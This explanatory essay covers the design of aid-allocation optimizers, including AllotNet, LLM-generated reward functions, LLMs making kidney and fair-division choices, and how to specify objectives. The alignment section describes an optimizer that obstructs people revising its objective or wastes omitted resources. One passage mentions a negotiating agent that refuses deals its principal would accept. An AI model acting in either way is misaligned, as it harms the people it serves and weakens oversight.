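*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model meant to help aid agencies decide which households to help first. Nowak designed the model to learn from Allot, an online study in which participants work through 27 dilemmas about aid, each with too little money to help everyone. Software scores every option on seven criteria, and AllotNet estimates the weights on those criteria that best explain people's choices. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients.

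AllotNet learns eight sets of weights and uses facts such as a participant's country, language and assigned role to estimate which sets describe that person best. Nowak explains that one set fitted to many cultures could average their views into a rule that none of them holds. But the planner uses only one weight per criterion, so someone must decide how to combine the eight sets before any money is spent.

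The planner considers up to 81 aid plans for each household. They differ in how much of the household's monthly shortfall they cover, how often and how long they pay, and whether the aid is cash, vouchers or food. It chooses at most one plan, pᵢ, for each household i, to maximize

W₁(p₁) + W₂(p₂) + … + Wₙ(pₙ)

while keeping the total cost within the budget. The value of a plan is

W = (0.5 + 0.5r) × (β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₇d₇).

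Each d is how much the plan would reduce the household's need on one criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another part of the model predicts these reductions, and d is zero if need would rise. Each β is the learned weight on that criterion, with negative weights set to zero. Finally, r is a prediction, also from 0 to 1, of how well the gains will last. A benefit certain to fade counts half as much as one certain to persist.

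Suppose a $120 plan reduces need by 0.4 on a criterion with weight 2 and by 0.1 on one with weight 1, and r is 0.6. The weighted reduction is 0.9, so the plan's value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 0.6 per $100. The software funds plans in order of value per dollar, highest first, until the money runs out.

### Households that the planner passes over

Nowak ran the planner on 400,000 simulated households with a budget of $12 million. It funded 40% of the households that had a shortfall, but only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest need scores. A household ranked 281st for need lacked 97% of its basic monthly budget and got nothing. One ranked 221,544th lacked 6% and got $5.90 a month, because that payment closed its gap. The formula determined whether aid went to the poorest households or to those where it helps most, a choice Haushofer and colleagues studied in Kenya.

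It also put large families at a disadvantage. The criteria measure how deep a household's need is but not how many people share it. Suppose two households are equally deprived and have no income, but one has two adults and the other has eight. Under AllotNet's cost rules, meeting the larger household's basic needs costs about three times as much. The two households' plans have the same value, so the smaller household comes first. If the formula counted people, the larger household's plan would be worth four times as much for three times the cost, and the order would reverse. Nowak acknowledges this and says a program that objected would need to add an explicit fairness constraint.

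Results on survey data from Somalia, Bangladesh, Libya and Colombia support the same conclusion. With a budget equal to a quarter of the combined three-month shortfall, the planner left out 23% to 78% of households in the two worst categories of food insecurity. In three of the four surveys, giving cash first to the households with the poorest diets left out fewer households in those categories.

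Nowak's safeguard allows the software to build a queue for human review but forbids it from rejecting anyone. However, when the money covers only 40% of those with a shortfall, people low in the queue are in effect rejected unless the reviewer changes the order.

### What a planted population can test

AllotNet has so far learned only from simulated participants. By late August 2026 only 12 people had answered Allot's questions, and Nowak set their answers aside as test traffic. Nowak instead chose the weights that eight types of people would give seven criteria, simulated about 100 million choices with some randomness, and trained AllotNet on those choices without showing it the weights. AllotNet then ranked the criteria in exactly the order the weights implied and sorted the simulated participants into groups that largely matched the eight types.

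It is worthwhile to test whether a method can recover weights that its designer planted, because nobody knows the true weights behind real choices and a plausible but wrong answer would be hard to spot. If a method fails this test, nobody should trust the weights it estimates for real people.

Nowak chose those weights, so passing the test doesn't show that anyone holds them. The test also favoured AllotNet, because the simulated people came in eight types, the number of sets AllotNet learns, and added up weighted criteria, as AllotNet assumes. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys often used rules of thumb instead. The real study will produce only several thousand comparisons per subgroup, which Nowak considers too few for AllotNet's most flexible component. The plan is to compare AllotNet with an established statistical method better suited to small samples.

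The planner's own test has a similar limit. Its plans achieved 99.4% of the value reached by a version that knew the true effects of aid in the simulation. Both versions used the same search method and the same kind of objective, so comparing them could not reveal a fault in the method or the objective.

Even weights that people really hold may be the wrong ones to use. Nowak deliberately added a bias towards participants' own group, since real people often have one, and gave AllotNet a setting that ignores it. That setting rests on a moral judgment that some common preferences should not guide aid, which can't be derived from choice data. Outsiders can't yet assess the seven criteria, because Nowak is withholding their names until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants.

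### Turning an instruction into a reward function

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about preventive care. Its mMitra program calls them once a week for 72 weeks, according to *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (2024). Many women stop listening, and ARMMAN has too few health workers to phone them all.

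Software therefore chooses whom to phone. It treats each woman as engaged if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, estimates how much a health worker's call would improve her engagement, and picks the women whose engagement would improve most. Researchers call this kind of problem a *restless multi-armed bandit*. A *reward function* sets how much each engaged woman counts, and by default all count equally. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which such software reduced the decline in engagement by about 30% in field use.

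Behari and colleagues wanted ARMMAN to be able to change priorities without a programmer. Their Decision-Language Model works in four steps:

1. A health expert types an instruction, such as to favour older mothers.
2. A language model, Gemini Pro, receives the instruction with a list of the facts recorded about each woman, and writes several reward functions as computer code.
3. Software works out a calling plan for each function and simulates which age, income and education groups would benefit.
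4. The language model picks the function whose results best fit the instruction and uses it as an example when it writes the next batch.

The researchers tested 16 instructions in a simulation built from anonymized data on 7,668 mothers. A score of 0 meant doing no better than phoning women at random, and 1 meant matching a reward function they had written for the same instruction. The full system averaged 0.93, compared with 0.87 without the fourth step and 0.57 for the default objective.

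These scores measure how closely the system matched the researchers' interpretation of each instruction, but the wording often allows more than one interpretation. To favour older mothers, the researchers' function gave an engaged woman in the oldest group 21 times the weight of one in any other group. One function from the language model also followed the instruction but gave her only 1.2 times the weight. For an instruction labelled "Technically Challenged", the researchers gave priority to women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. One generated function required both a husband's phone and a link to certain organizations, which would have left out many of the women the researchers had in mind.

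Behari and colleagues did not deploy the system, and they tested it only in English. They expect health experts to check which groups would benefit before anyone uses a generated function.

### Competing groups and side effects

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that when an instruction named two groups competing for the same calls, the Decision-Language Model sometimes heavily favoured one. Sometimes it even chose a function that harmed one group when another candidate function was better for both.

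In their Social Choice Language Model, a language model still writes the candidates, but a separate program selects one. The program scores each candidate on each part of the instruction and combines the scores using a rule the user chooses, so the user can see what determines the trade-off between groups. Suppose one candidate raises engagement by 30% among low-income women and 2% among older women, and another raises it by 12% in both groups. Adding the scores favours the first candidate, 32 to 24. Multiplying them, as the Nash product does, favours the second, 144 to 60. The max-min rule, which compares each candidate's lowest score, also favours the second, 12 to 2.

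An instruction can also affect people it doesn't mention. When the Decision-Language Model gave priority to low-income women, engagement fell among highly educated women, because income and education are related. Verma and colleagues tried adding a request to leave the distribution across unmentioned traits unchanged.

| System | Instruction | Combined gain for prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
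|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | Priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model | Priorities, without side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | Priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model | Priorities, without side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The last column measures side effects, meaning how much benefits shifted between groups that the instruction did not mention. When the language model made the selection, asking it to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the intended gain. The separate selector cut them by two-thirds without making the prioritized groups worse off. Part of that improvement results from the design, because the selector used the same measure of side effects that the researchers reported.

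These results also come from simulation, with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The women's traits and listening habits came from ARMMAN's records, but the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially because ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate those effects well. The data covered only income, education and age, so the selector could not protect a group defined by anything else, such as women in remote villages.

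### Language models choosing kidney recipients

A language model can also make the allocation decision itself, without anyone writing down an objective. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the same choices that earlier studies had given to people. The researchers described two patients in each prompt and asked the model which should get the only kidney.

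The models usually agreed with the majority of people when one patient was better on every count. Like people, they also favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed more over dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer. On the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey, many models gave drinking more weight than age, while people did the opposite. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, which amounts to a lexicographic order with age first. People made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

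Answers varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. Across 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. People also chose to flip a coin fairly often, while the models rarely did. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". This changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose, but they still rarely did so. An official who sees the same answer every time could easily miss that people are divided on the case.

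After further training on 3,960 human choices, the best of four smaller models, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of people's other choices, up from 58%. But a decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78%, and its yes-or-no rules are simple enough for an official to read. Training also made the models flip coins more often, though mostly in cases where people had made a choice.

### A newer model and a stricter standard

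*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, how much it valued each item, and what share it had received. They asked either whether the share was acceptable or whether the pirate wanted to swap with someone else, and counted a refusal to swap as acceptance. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same questions.

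| | Matched people's most common answer | Accepted share, "acceptable" question | Accepted share, swap question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 82% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68% | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 25% | 46% |

Phi-4, a small model, matched people best, so greater capability did not bring closer agreement. The wording strongly affected the responses of people and Phi-4, barely affected those of GPT-5.6-Terra, and shifted those of DeepSeek-R1 in the opposite direction. Most models nearly always accepted a division that was *envy-free*, meaning that no pirate would prefer another's share. The advanced reasoning models almost never accepted a division that was only close to envy-free, while people accepted one about half the time. Indivisible goods often can't be divided without envy, so a negotiating agent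 that applied this standard could refuse a deal that the person it represents would have accepted.

How a model is given the task also affects how well it divides goods for others. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that models' divisions did not match people's preferences and that models failed to use money to even out an unequal division. Some models did much better when they could choose from a list of possible divisions instead of producing their own.

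GPT-5.6-Terra was the newest model that Han and colleagues tested, and its successors may behave differently. The pirates also differed only in how they valued the items, so the study doesn't show how models weigh one person's need against another's greater need. *Street-Level AI* (2025) argues for testing models on homelessness services, where agencies already have standard triage scores, real records and human decisions to compare the models with.

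## How to specify an objective for an aid optimizer

To specify an objective well, an agency can start with the faults other organizations have found in theirs. The table lists the main cases.

| Case | Who set the objective | Proxy | Who could exploit it | What exposed a fault | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding America's queue | Feeding America | Pounds of food per client | Hardly anyone, since need came from population data | Food banks received offers of food they could not use | Bidding with shares, from 2005 |
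| US kidney exchanges | OPTN's committee and private registries | Points or matches in one match run | Hospitals, by keeping easy pairs out | Type O kidneys went to patients of other types | New OPTN points in 2019; hospital credits at one registry |
| US heart list | OPTN | Device supporting the heart | Hospitals, by choosing another device | Balloon-pump use more than tripled | No new rule yet; a continuous score is in development |
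| UK liver score | NHSBT and its working group | Survival gained within five years | Doctors, by admitting patients to hospital | Patients and researchers noticed the effect of age | One input set to zero in 2023, then a full review |
| US lung score | OPTN's committee, after a survey | Weighted attributes | Survey respondents with a stake | More lungs went out of sequence, for disputed reasons | More weight on distance, from May 2026 |
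| WFP's Optimus | WFP | Cost of an adequate ration | Officials, by inflating headcounts | Rations contained half a kilogram of peas | Limits on each food group |
| Food aid in Ethiopia | USAID and WFP | Food delivered to listed recipients | Local officials | USAID found widespread diversion | Digital registration and a smaller role for officials |
| AllotNet | Its designer | Reduction in need per dollar | Nobody yet | Very poor simulated households got nothing | Nothing yet |

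Some of these systems were doing well by their own measures when people noticed their faults. Feeding America's queue gave food banks almost exactly equal pounds per client, and Optimus found the cheapest ration that met its targets. Food bank directors spotted the queue's fault because they knew what was in their warehouses, and nutritionists spotted Optimus's because they knew what families would eat. Neither formula included this information. An agency that monitors only its objective can miss problems that its field staff and recipients see every day.

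### What carries over from one case to another

Prendergast gives two reasons why an artificial currency, called shares, suited food banks. More than a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a food bank that sees nothing it wants can save its shares and expect something better soon. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely, so saving is worthwhile. They know what they need, and they can bid twice a day.

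A heart patient needs one organ and may die before the next suitable one arrives, so a currency that patients could save up would not help them. But hospitals use the same exchange month after month, so credit schemes can work for them.

Displaced people may have no budget to bid with and no vote on the objective. An agency could give each family vouchers, but a family missing from the register would get none. People who move between camps also seldom sit on the committees that choose weights. A camp leader or local charity could bid on their behalf, but its bids would also reflect its own storage space and loyalties, and Aggarwal, Mertzanidis and colleagues showed that such delegated bidding can produce very poor outcomes in the worst case. A relief agency therefore has to rely more on data about need, and on whoever supplies the data.

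Transplant registries record which patients die waiting for an organ, but an aid agency may never learn what happened to a family it left out. To find out, it would have to pay for surveys of people it did not help, and few programs have a reason to do that unless the specification requires it.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that no contract covers every situation. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, people rely on law, custom and a shared sense of what the parties meant. A driver who has promised to deliver as many parcels as possible understands that this doesn't permit draining a clinic's generator for fuel. An optimizer has no such shared understanding to rely on unless someone builds it in.

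Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a designer values L things in amounts s₁, …, s_L, with an overall value U(s) that rises with each amount. The things draw on the same resources, so a plan is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each amount. The optimizer receives a fixed formula that includes only some of the amounts and rises with each one it includes.

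If the optimizer reaches a final plan, everything the formula omits will be at its lowest possible level. If anything omitted were above that level, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to improve something the formula includes.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the result is worse than any level of value the designer chooses. For every level u, the set of possible plans worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This can hold when each additional unit of a thing adds less value for the resources it uses. At least one omitted thing must also be able to fall far enough. The theorem then applies whichever things the formula includes, as long as it omits at least one.

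For example, suppose an agency has 100 truck-hours for food and clean water, and values the result at (hours on food) × (hours on water). It now spends 20 hours on food and 50 on water and leaves 30 unused, for a value of 1,000. An optimizer told to maximize food might first give the unused hours to food, which raises the value to 2,500, and then start taking hours from water. The value falls to 1,600 at 80 hours of food and 20 of water. It is 900 at 90 and 10, which is lower than at the start, and zero at 100 and 0.

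The theorem describes where optimization ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was positive but raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. An agency whose staff rewrite the truck plan each month may stop optimizing long before the harmful stage. The theorem is more useful for deciding what to check, which is anything that shares money, trucks or staff with what the objective counts. In Altmann's simulations, for example, the rule that delivered the most food did worst because tonnage doesn't account for storage costs.

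One remedy is to forbid the optimizer from changing anything the objective omits. Water would keep its 50 hours, food would get the 30 idle hours, and gains on the objective would not come at the expense of anything it omits. But the designer would have to protect things nobody has thought to list.

Another approach is to keep revising the objective to include whatever would currently benefit most from extra resources. With 20 hours on food and 50 on water, one more hour on food adds 50 to the value and one more on water adds 20, so the objective should include food. At 50 hours each, an extra hour adds the same value either way, and people should stop the optimizer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach yields steady improvement, provided that the optimizer never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision, and does not obstruct the people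 revising the objective. If the optimizer might waste resources without limit, the only safe course in their model is to switch it off at once.

Combining the remedies works even better. At each revision, the objective includes only the things that would gain most and least from extra resources, and the optimizer must leave everything else unchanged. If returns diminish, this process converges on the best possible state. It requires people to know what they value at the margin, and an agency can learn this only by keeping in touch with recipients.

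Learning the objective from a survey does not remove the problem. The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* covers objectives learned from data as well as those written by hand, and it measures the information a designer would have to supply. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit. The 8,092 choices between kidney patients that Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues collected therefore contain at most about a kilobyte, far too little to make a highly capable optimizer safe under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies to objectives that score only outcomes. An agency can also restrict what its optimizer may do, regardless of the outcome it predicts.

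### Which lies each objective rewards

Neither theorem deals with people who supply false data. In the earlier example, a relief agency has 40 truck-hours for two districts of 3,000 hungry people each, and serving 100 people takes one hour in A and three in B. Suppose that district officials now report the headcounts and the agency applies max-min to coverage, the share of the reported population that gets food. Each cell lists A's rations first and B's second.

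| What the program maximizes | Honest reports | B claims 6,000 people | A claims 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 3,000 / 333 | 3,000 / 333 | 4,000 / 0 |
| Lowest reported coverage (max-min) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 571 / 1,143 | 1,231 / 923 |
| Nash product, unweighted | 2,000 / 667 | 2,000 / 667 | 2,000 / 667 |
| Nash product, weighted by reported population | 2,000 / 667 | 1,333 / 889 | 2,286 / 571 |

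When B doubles its claim under max-min, both districts appear to have 19% coverage, but B's true coverage is 38%. B gains nothing from the same lie under the largest total, because the agency serves B only after finishing A. Under that objective, A benefits from lying instead. If A claims 4,000 people, the agency spends all 40 hours on A, carrying rations for 1,000 people who don't exist, and B gets nothing.

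The unweighted Nash product still splits the hours equally, whatever the districts claim. These lies have no effect only because the product ignores population, so B would get no extra help even if it really had 6,000 hungry people. Weighting the product by reported population corrects that but restores the incentive to exaggerate, because B gets two-thirds of the hours when it doubles its claim.

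Depending on the objective, B can gain by either understating or overstating its journey times. If the objective is the largest total, B gains by claiming to be easy to reach. When it says that serving 100 people takes 0.9 hours, the agency goes there first and stays for 27 hours, long enough to serve 900 people instead of 333. Under max-min, B gains by claiming to be hard to reach. A claim of six hours per 100 people gets it 34 hours, the same as doubling its headcount would.

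The choice of objective therefore also determines which figures the agency has to check. To find them, the agency can raise and lower each reported figure by various amounts, rerun the program, and see whether whoever supplied the figure gains. Testing only small changes would miss some lies. For example, when the objective is the largest total, B gains from misreporting journey times only if the false figures make B look quicker to serve than A.

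### From ends to weights

A specification should first state in plain words what the aid is meant to achieve, before anyone proposes a formula. The agency in the example might write that as few people as possible in either district should go a week without food. It should also set the period over which results will be judged at this stage. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that hospitals will argue for judging transplants after one year or after five, depending on which makes them look better. The UK liver score's five-year limit put younger patients at a disadvantage.

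Hard limits can then protect what the formula leaves out, as Optimus's limits on each food group protected families from absurd rations. Every limit involves a tradeoff, which the agency can calculate. If it maximizes the total but guarantees food for at least 500 people in B, it serves 2,500 in A. That is 167 more people in B and 500 fewer in A than if it maximized the total without the guarantee. Other limits should restrict the optimizer's actions, such as a ban on removing households from the register.

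People can judge a weight more easily when they see the trade-off it implies. For example, the points OPTN gives the most sensitized kidney patients are hard to interpret until someone converts them into years of waiting. An agency should print the implied trade-off beside every weight.

An agency should also set out in advance how priorities will change if supplies shrink. In the ventilator example from Echenique and colleagues, the planner stops treating the most vulnerable patients first once they exceed a certain share of the total. That share is 15% when there are ventilators for a fifth of patients and 20% when there are ventilators for three-fifths. Any agency whose budget might halve faces the same kind of decision, and if it waits for the crisis, it will choose the rule knowing exactly whom the rule favours.

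### Inputs, choice and appeals

For each input, the specification should record who supplies it and what they would gain by changing it. Feeding America's measure of need uses population statistics that food banks can't alter, whereas the heart rule depends on which devices doctors choose. The agency in the example could take journey times from its own drivers' records and population figures from a source outside the districts.

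Excluding an input can make predictions less accurate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* notes that being in hospital, the input that NHSBT later set to zero, was a statistically significant factor in the models for patients without cancer. An agency that drops a useful input should measure how much worse its predictions become, then decide whether protection from gaming is worth the lost accuracy.

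An agency can learn some of what recipients need only by letting them choose. Food banks revealed what they lacked once they could bid, but small ones also needed credit to compete. Prendergast reports that winning bids involving credit rose from 4% in the first 18 months to about 11% between 2008 and 2011. Only about half of food banks qualified for credit, and those that did used it for nearly a quarter of their wins. Displaced families could make simpler choices, such as between cash and food of equal cost. They should also be able to refuse an item without losing their place in the queue, which food banks could not do under the old system.

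Random audits can deter cheating on the inputs that participants still control, if the penalties are large enough to outweigh the gain. Honest participants also need a way to challenge the formula's results when they are wrong. US hospitals can request an exception score for a liver patient whose standard score understates the need for a transplant. UNOS's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* describes the procedure, which includes written guidance for hospitals and reviewers, voting rules, and an appeal if the board denies the request. The update also aims to send adult cases to reviewers with the relevant expertise.

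The number of appeals is a poor measure of satisfaction because a family in a camp may not know that it can appeal. Food bank directors, by contrast, knew about Feeding America's fairness committee and chose not to use it. Successful appeals are more informative. If many succeed on the same ground, such as the cost of caring for a disabled relative, the formula probably needs another factor.

### Tests and a dated review

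Before launch, the agency should replay past decisions under the proposed rule and several alternatives, as OPTN did with 136 kidney match runs. It should repeat the replay after every software update, including updates intended to change something else. When NHSBT introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an "unexpected and untested change" also reached the liver scheme and altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. NHSBT removed it eight days later. Running a fixed set of old cases through the new software would probably have caught the error before it affected any offers.

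A replay can't show how people will respond to a new rule, which was the weakness of OPTN's test of a same-hospital bonus. Forward simulation can model those responses by including participants who change their reports or leave. The agency in the example should simulate B doubling its claim. Altmann used nearly four years of bids to estimate how food banks would behave, but a new program has no such history and will have to test several guesses instead. Feeding America also let food banks practise for three months, and a simulation can't replace that practice.

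Once the system is running, reviewers should break down its results by group, because totals can hide differences between groups. NHSBT's ninety-month review found that in the years after the liver score began, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Those totals suggest only that results varied from year to year, but the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors also differed significantly between periods. The score may not have caused that difference, but a reviewer would have good reason to investigate it.

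The specification also needs a review date and a named person with the power to change the rule. Attia, Rowe and Harrison criticized the liver score from outside in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review of the scheme is complete, and Ian Rowe, one of those critics, will lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford. Naming them makes it clear whom to ask about delays. They will also need programmers and a deadline, since PSC Support has complained of long delays to earlier changes.

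### Gaming published rules and lobbying over revisions

Publishing a rule can show people how to game it, but an agency can't keep the rule secret from those who apply it every day, such as the local officials who manipulated scores in Colombia or the doctors who list heart patients. Secrecy mainly shuts out patients and researchers, who might find the rule's faults. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes how a patient named Meredith discovered the liver score's bias through an app, which let her see how the score behaved without understanding its internal workings.

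Gaming is a more serious worry when applicants meet a rule only once and can easily change what the rule measures. The Kenyan phone experiment suggests that a rule designed to resist gaming loses less from being disclosed, so an agency should try to replace inputs that are easy to fake before it decides to keep the rule secret. Either way, it can publish its goals, weights and results, and keep secret which files it will audit.

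But frequent revision gives every group a reason to campaign. In the two-district example, each step from the largest total towards max-min either moves food from A to B or leaves the split unchanged. An argument over α is therefore also a contest between the districts, and the better-organized one may win. Emergency powers make this worse if they let a board act before public comment, as OPTN's board did when it raised the weight on distance for lungs.

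Revising an objective infrequently also has drawbacks. Until 2019, OPTN's kidney exchange used points that dated from 2006. The guarantee that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove fails if the optimizer changes the world faster than people revise its objective. Campaigns can also provide useful information, as the objections to the UK's heart rule did.

A fixed review schedule can limit lobbying while still allowing the rule to change. The agency can update headcounts, journey times and survival estimates whenever new data arrive, using a method it has already published. Changes to goals and weights would wait for the review date, and each proposal would include a replay of past allocations showing who would gain and who would lose. An emergency change would lapse unless the next review confirmed it. Before each review, the agency would also have to seek out people who have no lobby, such as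 displaced families, because otherwise the schedule would mostly help well-organized groups time their lobbying.
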